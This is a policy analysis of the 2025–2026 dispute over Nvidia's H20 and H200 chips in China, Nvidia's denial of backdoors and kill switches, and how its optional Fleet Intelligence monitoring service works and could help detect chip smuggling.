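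Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, went further on 10 August. It said the H20 was not environmentally friendly, advanced or safe, and reminded consumers that they could choose not to buy it, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*.

*Yuyuan Tan how the United States installs backdoors in chips*, Futu's translation of the account, describes ways a backdoor could work. One idea was a hidden trigger in the H20's power-management module. At a preset time, temperature or voltage, the module would cut power to the core or push the voltage to a level that made the chip malfunction. The simplest version would stop a chip after 500 hours of use. Another idea was to alter the chip's startup firmware so that it first checked conditions such as the chip's location or whether it had authorisation.

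The start-up check is technically plausible, since it closely resembles the licences that American researchers had proposed in public. The 500-hour timer is less plausible, because 500 hours is just under three weeks of continuous running and Chinese companies had been using H20s for more than a year without any reported wave of failures. A timer could still be set for a much later date, or put only into a new batch. But the account described how an engineer might build such a device, and did not report that anyone had opened an H20 and found one.

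### From discouragement to purchases by permission

The first report of guidance against buying the chip came on 12 August, within two weeks of the summons. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that the authorities had sent notices to a range of companies over the previous few weeks. The notices discouraged use of the H20, most strongly for government or national-security work by state enterprises or private companies. They did not formally impose a general ban, but Reuters later wrote that Beijing had blocked H20 sales from around August, and Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI-chip market had shrunk to zero.

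The next large test was the H200, a chip from the same Hopper generation as the H20 but with roughly six times the performance. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell it to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of each sale going to the US Treasury. Chinese technology companies ordered more than two million at around $27,000 each, when Nvidia had 700,000 in stock.

On 8 January 2026, Nusca, in *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders* (2026), noted reports that the Chinese government had told technology companies to pause orders for the chip. A week later Reuters reported, in The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*, that the customs authorities had told their agents not to let the H200 into the country. It also reported that officials had called technology companies to meetings on 13 January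 and told them not to buy the chip unless necessary. One source described the wording as "basically a ban for now". The officials gave no reasons and did not say whether the measure was permanent.

Two weeks later, on 28 January, Reuters reported in The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200* that China had approved the three companies to buy more than 400,000 H200s in total, on conditions that officials were still deciding. One of its sources said the terms were too restrictive and customers were not yet placing orders. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported that the US had meanwhile licensed about ten Chinese buyers, but that Nvidia had not delivered any chips to them.

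*Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reported on 9 July 2026 that Beijing planned to let selected companies buy limited numbers of Nvidia chips. The day before, the technology news site The Information had reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI company DeepSeek about the coming approvals, and that buyers would have to explain why Chinese chips would not meet their needs. Five days later, the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

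The first sizeable deliveries followed in the summer. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, published on 19 August, cited a Financial Times report that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. Together, that is around 1% of the two million that Chinese firms had ordered. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, had to approve every purchase. Regulators also wanted buyers to keep most of their chips in Hong Kong, which did not have enough electricity to run them. In early September the shipments were still small and tightly controlled, according to *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (Fadilpasic, 2026).

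None of these reports mentions a security test that the H200 had to pass. In December 2025, while Beijing was deciding what to do about the H200, Nvidia described optional software for monitoring GPUs, including their location. No official Chinese reaction to that software is on record, and Reuters' two accounts of the January decisions do not mention one. Chinese officials often don't disclose their reasons, so they may have objected to the software without saying so publicly.

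### Why Beijing acted

The published evidence does not prove why China questioned the H20's security, and different parts of the government may have had different motives. ChinaTalk's *H20 Hate From Official China* distinguishes the security services, which generally distrust foreign technology and have no particular wish for foreign AI chips, from the industrial policy ministries, which want to build up Chinese manufacturers while keeping access to Nvidia's chips for as long as they need them.

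The security concern seems at least partly genuine. Chinese officials had worried about identifiable American processors since the Pentium III, long before China had an AI-chip industry to protect. The Ministry of State Security issued its warning before the summons, and the August notices were strictest about government and security work, where a backdoor would do the most harm. American legislators were in fact discussing ways to change how diverted chips worked.

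But fear of a backdoor in the H20 doesn't explain the later decisions well. If officials believed that Nvidia could switch off its Hopper chips, they should have been at least as worried about the H200, because companies would use it for their most demanding work. But within six months of the summons, officials approved the H200 in principle for three of the country's largest technology companies. Sending most of the chips to Hong Kong would keep foreign hardware out of mainland data centres, but a kill switch would work just as well in Hong Kong.

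ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026) reports that a Reuters review of Chinese procurement notices, contracts and investment plans found more than $3 billion in projects tied to restricted Nvidia processors. The buyers included local government ventures, state-owned engineering groups and universities. The total includes plans as well as finished installations, so it is better evidence of what these bodies wanted than of what they obtained. Still, many state-linked organisations were apparently not deterred, which casts doubt on the possibility that Beijing accepted a risk for private internet companies that it would not accept for the state.

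Support for domestic chips fits the record better. By January 2026 Chinese companies had products that rivalled the H20 but still lagged far behind the H200, according to Reuters. Beijing blocked the H20 and rationed the H200, which it could not yet replace. According to reports, buyers had to justify choosing Nvidia over a Chinese supplier, and officials discussed making them buy a set proportion of domestic chips with each H200 order. Analysts told Feng that the July easing was meant to relieve a temporary shortage of computing power for training while Chinese chipmakers caught up. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* had already argued in 2025 that Washington's hope of keeping China dependent on American AI technology clashed with Beijing's drive for self-reliance.

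A desire to help Huawei does not fully explain the public summons about tracking and remote shutdown, because the Chinese government could have sent out quiet purchasing instructions instead, as it later did with the H200. The security complaint still served industrial policy by giving companies a reason to avoid a chip they otherwise wanted. Xiang Ligang told China Daily that such concerns would speed up the adoption of Chinese chips.

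The evidence that China was bargaining with Washington is mostly timing. The CAC acted two days after American and Chinese negotiators finished trade talks in Sweden. Semafor's *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports* (2026) linked the January approvals to warmer relations before Trump's planned April visit, and Reuters listed bargaining among the possible motives for the customs block. But there were so many meetings in these months that almost any decision would have fallen close to one. China's commerce ministry also denied that the US had lifted the H20 ban at China's request. If so, access to that chip would be an odd thing to bargain over, though withholding purchases could still have served as leverage for something else.

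ChinaTalk suggests that Beijing was also putting pressure on Nvidia itself. If Nvidia feared losing its Chinese customers, it would have more reason to fight location-verification bills in Washington, and ChinaTalk credits the Chinese complaints with provoking Nvidia's blog post against kill switches. Nvidia had its own reasons to oppose the bills, and Huang had been playing down chip smuggling since May. But the summons made the commercial risk much easier to demonstrate, because Nvidia could now point to a regulator that had questioned its chips over a feature American law did not yet require.

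## Nvidia rejects kill switches and backdoors, August 2025

On 5 August 2025, five days after the CAC summons, Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr. Reber was a former US government cybersecurity official, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). In the post, he denied that Nvidia's GPUs had kill switches or backdoors and argued that no government should require them. The post did not mention location verification or remote attestation, so it was unclear how much of the argument applied to a chip that only reports home.

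### A post for Beijing and Washington

Nvidia released the post in English and Chinese, as Tom's Hardware noted in *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Chinese officials suspected that the H20 already had hidden controls, while some American policymakers wanted future chips to have them. Reber wrote that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", addressing the Chinese suspicion with "do not" and the American proposal with "should not".

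Journalists disagreed about the post's main audience. MLex saw an attempt to reassure Chinese regulators. A news report discussed on Slashdot under the title *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* described it as aimed at US lawmakers. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches* treated it as a reply to both, which fits the text best. Reber gave reasons why Nvidia's chips should not have kill switches or backdoors, but he offered no audit or test result that a suspicious regulator could use to check his claim that they do not.

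Some coverage also went beyond what Reber had written. The headline of Telecom Live's *Nvidia reiterates its chips have no backdoors, urges US against location verification* includes a demand that is not in his post. HotHardware described the American bill as requiring GPS tracking and a mechanism to stop diverted chips from booting, but the July draft required only location verification. Brodkin (2025) explained in *Nvidia warns of “disaster” if it has to put kill switch* that critics feared a clause ordering further study could lead to a kill switch later.

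Transformer observed that Nvidia regards tracking and backdoors as the same problem, because either could make foreign customers lose trust in the company. The two may have the same effect on sales, but that doesn't make them technically alike.

### The argument, applied to three features

Reber argued that a control built into a chip is a single point of failure, and that hackers and hostile governments will exploit it. He also argued that nobody can remove it from the hardware afterwards, and that customers who know about it will stop trusting American technology. He said security should come instead from several layers of protection, thorough testing, and software that runs with the user's knowledge and consent.

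How well this works depends on the feature. A remote shutdown command can stop the chip, while a compulsory signed report only describes its state or location. An optional software report may contain the same information, but the owner chooses whether to install the software and can remove it.

| Premise | Remote shutdown command | Compulsory signed report | Optional software report |
|---|---|---|---|
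| It is a single point of failure | Applies fully | Applies to the monitoring, not to the chip's work | Applies to the monitoring, not to the chip's work |
| Attackers will exploit it | Applies, with the worst consequences | Applies, with smaller consequences | Applies to owners who install it |
| Nobody can remove it | Applies if it is in the silicon | Applies to the chip's key, but not to the software | Does not apply |
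| It damages trust | Applies | Applies | Applies weakly, while it stays optional |
| Users should know and consent | Rules it out | Counts against it | Allows it |

### Failures and attackers

Reber opened with a long list of machines with Nvidia GPUs, including CT scanners, air-traffic radar, self-driving cars and casino machines. A single command that could stop them would clearly be dangerous, but the list exaggerated how widely the danger extended. The bill covered only export-controlled accelerators and, according to Tom's Hardware, some high-end consumer GPUs. Still, a hospital or a supercomputing centre may well depend on data-centre chips, and a stolen key or a mistaken command could disable many of those chips at once.

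Reporting systems have single points of failure too. A thief who obtained the signing key behind Nvidia's root certificate could make nonexistent chips appear genuine. If the verifier's servers went down, thousands of compliant chips would miss their check-ins on the same day. Scanners that use the chips would keep working as long as a missed check-in led to an inspection. But a rule that automatically cut off chips for missing a check-in would turn the reporting system into a kill switch.

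Petrie, one of the leading advocates of off-switches, partly agreed with Reber about single points of failure, conceding in September 2025 that firmware-based off-switches could be vulnerable to physical attacks on single points. The later design therefore spreads thousands of blocking circuits across the chip. This makes the control harder for a smuggler to remove, since breaking one circuit leaves the others in place. It does much less to address Reber's worry, which an owner might share, that the control will be misused, because whoever can authorise the chip still controls all the circuits.

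The claim that attackers will exploit a built-in control is harder to limit to shutdown. Reber recalled Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws made public in 2018 that could let a program read memory it should not have been able to access. Governments and industry had rushed to fix them, and Reber thought it perverse for governments now to ask for new flaws. The comparison is imperfect because nobody designed Spectre or Meltdown as a control. If anything, they support the broader point that features meant to be harmless can turn out to be dangerous. Software that answers messages from a remote server gives attackers another target, whether the law requires it or the customer chose it.

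An attacker who captures a shutdown command can stop other people's work, whereas one who breaks a reporting system may learn where chips are or send false reports, and would need another flaw to get from the reporting program into the rest of the server. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that a flaw in the location mechanism could expose chips in sensitive American government and military systems, because the same products are sold in the United States. That is a good objection to reporting itself. The paper's more alarming warning, that attackers could disable the chips, rests mainly on a kill switch that the bill did not yet require.

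Two papers published shortly before the post give Reber some technical support, although they come from people who want AI agreements to be verifiable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says the security features of current and next-generation AI chips appear unlikely to be robust, partly because most high-performance chips do not undergo practices such as attack tests by leading outside experts. This reason is also awkward for Reber, who presented "rigorous internal testing, independent validation" as the industry's alternative to built-in controls.

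*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers signed location reports straightforward to build but likely to have vulnerabilities. The main danger is that someone steals a chip's signing key, and the paper finds it unclear how well the H100 protects its key. A thief could use the key to fake the chip's location, which would mislead a regulator but not harm the customer. Weak chip security is therefore more dangerous in a kill switch than in a location report, which it mostly makes less useful.

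### What an owner cannot remove

Reber called a hardwired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control". This is true of circuits in the silicon. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that fixing flawed security features could mean replacing millions of expensive chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy adds that older chips would stay vulnerable even if Congress later updated the rules, and that security teams already struggle with products their makers no longer support.

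A kill switch can also be built in firmware, which a maker can replace, instead of being hardwired. Petrie's earlier design for expiring licences worked this way. Such a switch would not be permanent, but it would still be beyond the user's control if only Nvidia could issue the new firmware. Reber's phrase combines these two separate complaints, and the one about control matters more to an owner.

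The permanent part of a reporting system is the secret key already in each H100. Reber did not treat this key as a flaw, and Nvidia sells the attestation that depends on it as a security feature. The location check would come in an update, which Nvidia could fix if it found a bug. Petrie, who used to write firmware at Intel, told AI Frontiers in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that he didn't think the update would be much work.

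The owner of a chip under a compulsory scheme might still be unable to turn the check off, because a legal duty can bind a buyer as firmly as a circuit does. A law is easier to reverse, since Congress can repeal it while Nvidia can't remove a circuit from chips it has sold, but a data-centre company in Malaysia can't change either one.

### Trust in American technology

Of Reber's premises, the one about trust is the strongest reason to oppose compulsory reporting, because it concerns what buyers believe. The CAC had just summoned Nvidia over features that nobody has shown the H20 to have. A signed report might do no harm to the chip's work and still lose Nvidia a sale.

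Evidence soon appeared that Chinese objections went beyond shutdown. A commentary from China's state broadcaster CGTN (2025) warned of espionage if hardware "is designed to monitor users or be remotely disabled", and treated the two alike. It suggested that physical trackers hidden in shipments showed that the US could enforce its rules without surveillance inside the chip. Trackers cover the journey, which check-ins miss, but they are little use once someone has unpacked the server.

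Buyers in friendlier countries may also object. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could benefit if customers see their products as less burdened by politics. *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, an opinion article in Dataquest, predicts that Chinese companies would advertise their chips as free of tracking. The article objects much more to the government's mandate than to voluntary location checks.

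These predictions give little indication of how many buyers would leave. In 2025 Huawei was still far behind American chipmakers in quality and scale, according to Transformer, so a customer who disliked reporting might have bought Nvidia's chips anyway. The CAIS Action Fund, an American advocacy group, argues in *The Chip Security Act*, its defence of the bill, that if the US can't tell where chips go, it will have to restrict sales to whole regions, which also pushes buyers towards China. AI Frontiers suggested that location checks could also ease sales to countries with good relations with both the US and China.

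The effect of compulsory reporting on trust depends on what the buyer would otherwise get. It is a burden if the alternative is an ordinary sale, but a buyer who would otherwise be refused an export licence may welcome it. Reber considered only kill switches and backdoors, and compared them only with an ordinary sale.

### The line between hardware and optional software

Supporters of built-in controls often pointed to phones, which owners can locate or wipe remotely after a theft. Reber rejected the comparison because "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". He compared a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

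The reply is a good argument against a kill switch held by a government or a chipmaker. The owner of a stolen phone decides whether to lock it, whereas in Reber's example the dealer has that power over the driver's car. But the sentence combines several differences. The phone feature is optional software that its owner knows about and controls, while the kill switch Reber describes is mandatory, secret, built into the hardware and outside the owner's control. Most proposals for AI chips fall between the two.

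In sorting the proposals, whether a feature is in hardware or software matters less than who knows about it, who can refuse it, and whether it can do anything besides report. Nvidia's attestation key is in hardware, but an owner can choose not to use it. Petrie's expiring licence would stop the chip, even though it can be in firmware.

The owner of a chip with a secret control hasn't agreed to the control, can't refuse it and may lose the use of the chip. Reber's statement that there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" applies to such controls, and almost nobody in the debate disagreed with it. It does not apply to the published American designs for expiring licences, which were not secret.

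Compulsory reporting is open and leaves the chip running, but the owner can't refuse it, as they could with optional reporting. Reber approved of optional reporting and rejected secret control, but he wrote nothing about the open, compulsory reporting that Congress was considering. His argument about consent counts against it, but his argument for layered security and independent testing doesn't, because an openly documented location check could be independently tested as thoroughly as any other software.

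Consent is a limited protection, because a company may agree to reporting either to learn whether its own chips are healthy or because Nvidia won't sell to it otherwise. Reber did not explain whether both count as consent.

### Supporters reply that finding a chip is not disabling it

CAIS Action Fund claimed to share the rejection of backdoors, kill switches and spyware in Reber's title. It cited a version of the bill that ruled out any requirement for a kill switch. It argued that a delay-based location check is not a backdoor, because the owner knows about the software and it uses the same authenticated channels as attestation. It said the check is also not a kill switch, because a chip moved to another country would keep working at full speed, or spyware, because it would reveal nothing about the models or data on the chip.

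The part about kill switches is right for any check that can only measure and report. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, made the same point about privacy to AI Frontiers, adding that the check would show "not even where exactly the chip is". CAIS Action Fund expects more precision, with chips located to within about 50 miles (80 km). If we assume only that signals travel no faster than light in optical fibre, a single landmark could show this only if the signed reply came back within 0.8 milliseconds, including signing time. That would require a nearby landmark. Otherwise, the system would have to combine several landmarks and assume typical internet delays, which would make it easier to deceive.

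The group's answer on backdoors has a more serious weakness. It quotes Reber as writing that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors", but leaves out the word "optional" at the start. The bill would have made the feature compulsory. The group shows that a compulsory check need not be secret or destructive, but not that Reber had endorsed one.

CAIS Action Fund also argues that companies like Nvidia already collect more invasive data than location, such as each GPU's power use and temperature. Much of that monitoring happens on the data-centre operator's own machines, where the operator decides who sees the data. A foreign customer may reasonably object more to sending a rough location to an American company than to recording detailed temperatures that stay in the building. The group says companies would hold the location data and tell the authorities only about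 credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This would limit what the US government routinely sees, but the chip's owner would still have to trust the company holding the data.

Security specialists did not uniformly support either side. Software experts quoted in a December 2025 news report carried by LexisNexis said Nvidia could add location verification without compromising its chips' security. Bruce Schneier, who had criticised Intel's serial number in 1999, repeated the Chinese accusation on 7 August without endorsing or rejecting it (Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* (2025), some technology policy experts feared that tracking would raise privacy concerns and eventually lead to more intrusive controls on the chip. Careful engineering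 of the first version cannot fully address that fear, because it concerns what future governments might do.

Nvidia had already accepted part of the supporters' case. AI Frontiers reported that by May the company had acknowledged that a system to send "limited telemetry", including location and system configuration, was technically feasible. Reber is therefore unlikely to have left out location reporting because Nvidia had never considered it.

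### What the post left Nvidia free to do

In the post, Reber committed Nvidia to chips without backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and wrote that this would never change. Read strictly, that commitment excludes secret reporting and any version of Petrie's expiring licences, in firmware or silicon, that someone other than the owner could use to stop the chip.

Reber's post does not object to attestation. Reber praised "open, transparent software" for diagnostics, performance monitoring, bug reporting and patching, so Nvidia could also offer a program that reports on a chip's condition. The post does not rule out such a program estimating location or sending its results to Nvidia's servers, provided that the customer knows and agrees. In December 2025, Nvidia announced a monitoring agent almost exactly like this, for customers to install themselves, as The Standard reported in *Nvidia builds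 location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*.

Reber made no promise about who else might see the results. Nvidia could pass them to BIS with the customer's agreement. It could also refuse repairs, updates or further sales to a customer whose chips stopped reporting, since this would not stop a chip that was already running. Owners could also have a switch to disable stolen GPUs, like the one on a phone, if they alone controlled it.

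The post is least clear about whether Nvidia could make reporting a condition of sale. Reber's language about optional features and user control suggests it would not, but he never pledged that reporting would always be optional or that Nvidia would resist a law requiring it. In November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its monitoring service. That requirement is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the post, although a buyer who signs the contract has formally consented.

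## Nvidia's optional monitoring service, December 2025 to October 2026

Four months after David Reber's post, Nvidia announced the kind of monitoring program his post had allowed for. Customers install it on their own servers, and it sends readings from their GPUs to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia made it generally available in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence. Because owners can refuse or remove the service, it avoids most of Reber's objections but is a weak way to catch an owner who diverts chips.

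### From private demonstration to free product

The first public account, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025), cited unnamed sources. It reported on 9 December that Nvidia had built technology that could indicate which country a chip was in, and had demonstrated it privately in the preceding months. Buyers could choose to install it as a software update. It would use the GPU's confidential-computing features, the same family that Nvidia uses for attestation.

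Nvidia was vaguer in public. A spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that the software would monitor "fleet health, integrity, and inventory", but the company did not formally confirm that it could locate a GPU. In its post *Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management*, Nvidia presented the service as a way to save energy, spot failing parts and keep GPUs busy, and did not mention smuggling or export controls. It repeated the August denial with one addition, writing that its GPUs "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors", which does not rule out tracking by software.

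The post also promised that customers could view their GPUs by "compute zone", a group of machines in the same physical or cloud location. Tom's Hardware concluded from this that the software could detect where the hardware was, but compute zones are poor evidence for that because customers assign them. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* explains that in an early version, customers sorted machines into zones by hand. Since version 1.4.2, customers have supplied the zone when setting up each machine, according to Nvidia's *Inventory* guide.

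In December, Nvidia had a product page for a service called GPU Health, which was apparently the same service. Cloud companies including Lambda and IREN tried early versions. Converge Digest reported the general release on 13 May 2026. The service is free to owners and operators of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and to their cloud tenants.

### From the server to the customer's dashboard

Fleet Intelligence combines an agent, which is a small program that the customer installs on each server, with a service that runs on Nvidia's computers. To connect them, an administrator creates a token in Nvidia's portal and runs an enrolment command on the customer's server. The command exchanges the token for a credential. The agent stores the credential and the addresses of Nvidia's servers, and uses the credential for every later report. The customer's server appears in the portal one to five minutes after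 enrolment.

The agent takes many of its readings from Data Center GPU Manager, the tool that some experts had suspected of letting Nvidia track the H20. Unlike that tool, the agent sends the readings to Nvidia, and the operator has to install it.

For each GPU, the agent collects power use, temperature, clock speed, utilisation, memory use and errors. It also collects readings on the server's processor, memory, disks and network, along with operating system, driver and firmware versions and identifiers such as GPU serial numbers. Nvidia says in its general-release post that the agent collects only machine telemetry and state data, so it should not send customers' models or files. The readings could still be sensitive. Thousands of GPUs running near full power for weeks would suggest that a company was training a large model, and a foreign government might not want an American company to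 know that.

The agent sends telemetry in near real time, at an interval the customer can change. It also sends heartbeats, short messages that show it is still running. Firmware checks run once a day or whenever the customer asks for one. The service keeps the data for 365 days unless the customer chooses a different period.

The customer sees all this through dashboards, alerts and downloadable reports in a portal on Nvidia's NGC cloud platform. If a cloud company rents out the machines, both it and its tenant can set up their own alerts. Nvidia stores the data and says it will continuously gather anonymous signals about faults from everyone who uses the service, to improve its predictions of hardware failure. Neither the December post nor the general-release post mentions giving data to a government.

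Version 1.5 added a feature that could help with government audits. According to the release notes in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* documentation, customers can request a PDF of their inventory with Nvidia's digital signature. An auditor could then confirm that the list came from Nvidia's service and that nobody had edited it afterwards. The signature would not show that the list was complete, since the list can include only machines the customer enrolled, so the auditor would need a separate record of what the customer had bought.

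Nvidia (2026) lists the agent's code publicly under the Apache 2.0 licence, so customers can read it. They can also have the agent write its output to a file and inspect what it collects. But Nvidia promised to publish only the agent, not the cloud software that receives the data, and outsiders cannot see how Nvidia processes a report after it arrives.

### How it checks firmware and location

The firmware check is ordinary remote attestation, run daily. The agent collects the GPU's signed measurements and sends them to Nvidia's attestation service, which returns a pass or fail result for the dashboard.

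This check works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the two newest generations of GPU at the time of release. Fleet Intelligence also supports the older Hopper generation and, since version 1.4, two generations before that, but without attestation. The service can report the temperature of an H20, a Hopper chip, every few minutes but cannot verify its firmware, even though Nvidia already sold attestation for the H100, another Hopper chip. Nvidia did not explain in its release post why the service lacks attestation for older chips.

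It matters for export control. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Many of those were probably Hopper chips, since Nvidia only began shipping Blackwell in quantity around the end of 2024.

Nvidia has published much less about location. The release notes show that the service stores a location for each machine and one for each compute zone, but not where these locations come from. Tom's Hardware, following Reuters, described a method that estimates location by timing messages between the customer's systems and Nvidia's servers. According to PC Guide, the result is about as accurate as looking up an IP address. Such a lookup usually gives the right country but is less reliable for the city.

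Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), relying on an article in Tech Times, reported an independent estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that delay-based checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. The figure appears to come from *Tracking AI Chips*, a CSET report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. It is an estimate for the method in general, not the result of a test on Fleet Intelligence.

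CSET's figure is also a best case. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the Chip Security Act, gives a median error of about 60 miles. The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. CSET's figure probably depends on having landmarks close to the chip, or on assumptions about typical internet delays.

Precision of 20 miles, or even 60, is enough to distinguish central Malaysia from China, but not to distinguish some data centres in Singapore from others across the strait in Malaysia. A well-resourced adversary might also falsify the result, so a location that looks right is weaker evidence than a valid firmware signature.

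### Changes that would look odd

Nvidia designed Fleet Intelligence to find broken and misconfigured machines. Many of the readings it collects would also change if someone moved a server or tampered with it.

| Data | When the service receives it | What might look odd |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat | Regularly, while the agent runs | A server stops reporting |
| Power, temperature, utilisation and errors | In near real time | A busy server suddenly falls idle, or new hardware errors appear |
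| Serial numbers and software versions | After enrolment, with later updates | A GPU disappears from a server, or its driver or firmware version changes |
| Signed firmware measurements | Daily or on demand, on Blackwell and Vera Rubin only | The firmware does not match Nvidia's expected values |
| Estimated location | Nvidia does not state how often | A server appears to be in another country |

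The failed firmware check is the strongest of these signals. Nvidia says the GPU signs the firmware measurements itself, so a faulty sensor or a typing error is unlikely to explain a mismatch. A mismatch might still have an innocent cause, such as an unusual firmware version. The routine check runs daily, so the owner might not learn of a change until the next day.

The other readings come from software on the owner's server. They help an owner who suspects a thief or a careless contractor, but a regulator who suspects the owner should give them less weight. Intel's serial number had the same weakness.

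Machines that have not been tampered with can also produce suspicious reports. In version 1.3, Nvidia fixed a bug that made its Blackwell-generation GB200 systems show duplicate serial numbers, which would have alarmed an inspector looking for cloned chips. In version 1.7, Nvidia added a separate error for when the firmware check could not run because the GPU did not offer a protocol that the check uses. Monitoring for tampering requires this distinction because a check that never ran is much weaker evidence of tampering than one that failed.

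The monitoring service might not detect a physical attack that leaves the firmware unchanged. The server would go offline during the attack, but servers also go offline for repairs.

### What happens when the reports stop

When heartbeats stop arriving, the service marks the machine as offline and shows when it was last seen. The customer can receive alerts by email or on the messaging service Slack. Version 1.8 added a chart of the percentage of machines online over the previous ten days, with details of individual machines.

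Nvidia's documentation treats a machine that stops reporting as a maintenance problem. It describes no step in which Nvidia asks the customer for an explanation, compares the gap in reporting with shipping records or tells BIS. Customers can mute a type of alert across their whole fleet. Since version 1.7, they have also been able to make the service remove machines automatically after a set time offline. This setting is off by default, and Nvidia keeps a record of each removal and still lists removed machines in inventory and error reports. The record would help an investigator only if the customer or Nvidia shared it.

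The alerts therefore go to the owner, which helps if the owner is the victim. A cloud company whose servers are stolen from a warehouse would know which machines were missing and when each last reported. But if the owner is a shell company that bought the chips to divert them, the alerts go to the smuggler.

Owners also have many legitimate reasons to stop a machine from reporting. They can stop the agent with a standard Linux command or unenrol it, which deletes its credentials and the addresses of Nvidia's servers. Nvidia's *Usage* guide suggests unenrolling a machine when it reaches the end of its service, when the customer switches to a different backend, or when there is a problem with authentication. All the unenrolment steps Nvidia lists take place on the machine itself. On Nvidia's service, an unenrolled machine would presumably look much like one that had lost power.

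Software faults can have the same effect. Before version 1.2, the agent could stop exporting data when the GPU's driver hung. Even if 99% of a company's 10,000 servers are online, 100 are offline at any given moment. An investigator would need to know which of those were down for scheduled repairs, which had a failed network switch, and which were no longer there.

Nvidia has added some features that would make this sorting easier. Since version 1.3, heartbeats have not depended on the telemetry schedule, so a slow telemetry upload need not be mistaken for a dead machine. Since version 1.6, the agent has also reported to the service how often it takes readings. But the IAPS scheme and similar proposals rely on an obligation to report and on someone outside the company who acts when reports stop, and the service still lacks both.

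Fleet Intelligence also has no deadline for a chip's first report after a sale, and an optional service could hardly impose one. Refusing to enrol is normal, so no one can infer much from a refusal. Voltgrid News reported that the service covered more than 100,000 GPUs by the end of November 2026. That is less than a quarter of the number of chips that smugglers are thought to have taken into China in two years. The companies most willing to join are also likely to be those with the least to hide.

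As a safeguard against diversion, the optional version is mainly useful to honest owners. It can help them discover a theft, and it gives them evidence to show an auditor. It offers little protection against a buyer who planned to divert the chips from the start.

### The service and the August objections

Fleet Intelligence clearly meets Reber's demand for consent when a company owns its servers and runs its own work on them, because the company has to install the agent, create a token and enrol each machine. Consent is less clear in a rented data centre, where the operator may install the agent on machines that tenants use and so send the tenants' patterns of use to Nvidia. A company's agreement also doesn't bind its government. A Malaysian operator may be happy with the dashboard while officials in Kuala Lumpur dislike an American company holding an inventory of the country's AI chips.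 Consent became a much weaker protection on 30 November 2026, when Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the service (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

Nvidia announced the agent, documented it and published its code, so it is not a backdoor in the usual sense. The main exception to this openness is the location method, which is undocumented. Nvidia could explain how the method works and how accurate it is without publishing every detail of its defences. Publishing the agent's code also does not reassure a buyer who, like the CAC, suspects the GPU itself.

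Remote control was Reber's most serious concern, and on this point the service is consistent with the August promise. Nvidia describes the agent as read-only and unable to change a GPU's configuration. If a firmware check fails, the service produces an alert, and the GPU keeps running if the connection is lost. Fleet Intelligence is therefore not a kill switch, and its documentation describes no command that would make it one.

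Nvidia wrote the agent to be read-only, but the setup instructions have administrators run it with full system privileges, so a later version could in principle do more. Customers can guard against this by reading the code before they update. Reber's warning about attackers also applies to some extent. In version 1.2, Nvidia tightened several of the agent's security checks and, for one type of installation, blocked access to it from elsewhere on the network. Such fixes are routine in new software, but they support the view of the bill's critics that reporting tools need defending too.

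Owners can easily remove the agent, unlike the hardwired controls that Reber called permanent flaws. An owner who removes it loses only the dashboard and the alerts, though data already sent stays on Nvidia's servers until the retention period ends.

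## The fight over a US location-verification law, 2026

A smuggler can decline an optional service, so supporters of tracking wanted Congress to make some form of checking compulsory. The Chip Security Act would do that for exported data-centre AI chips. By mid-2026 its sponsors had rewritten it to address many of the industry's complaints, and the new version might not require chips to report home at all. The chipmakers' main trade association still opposed it.

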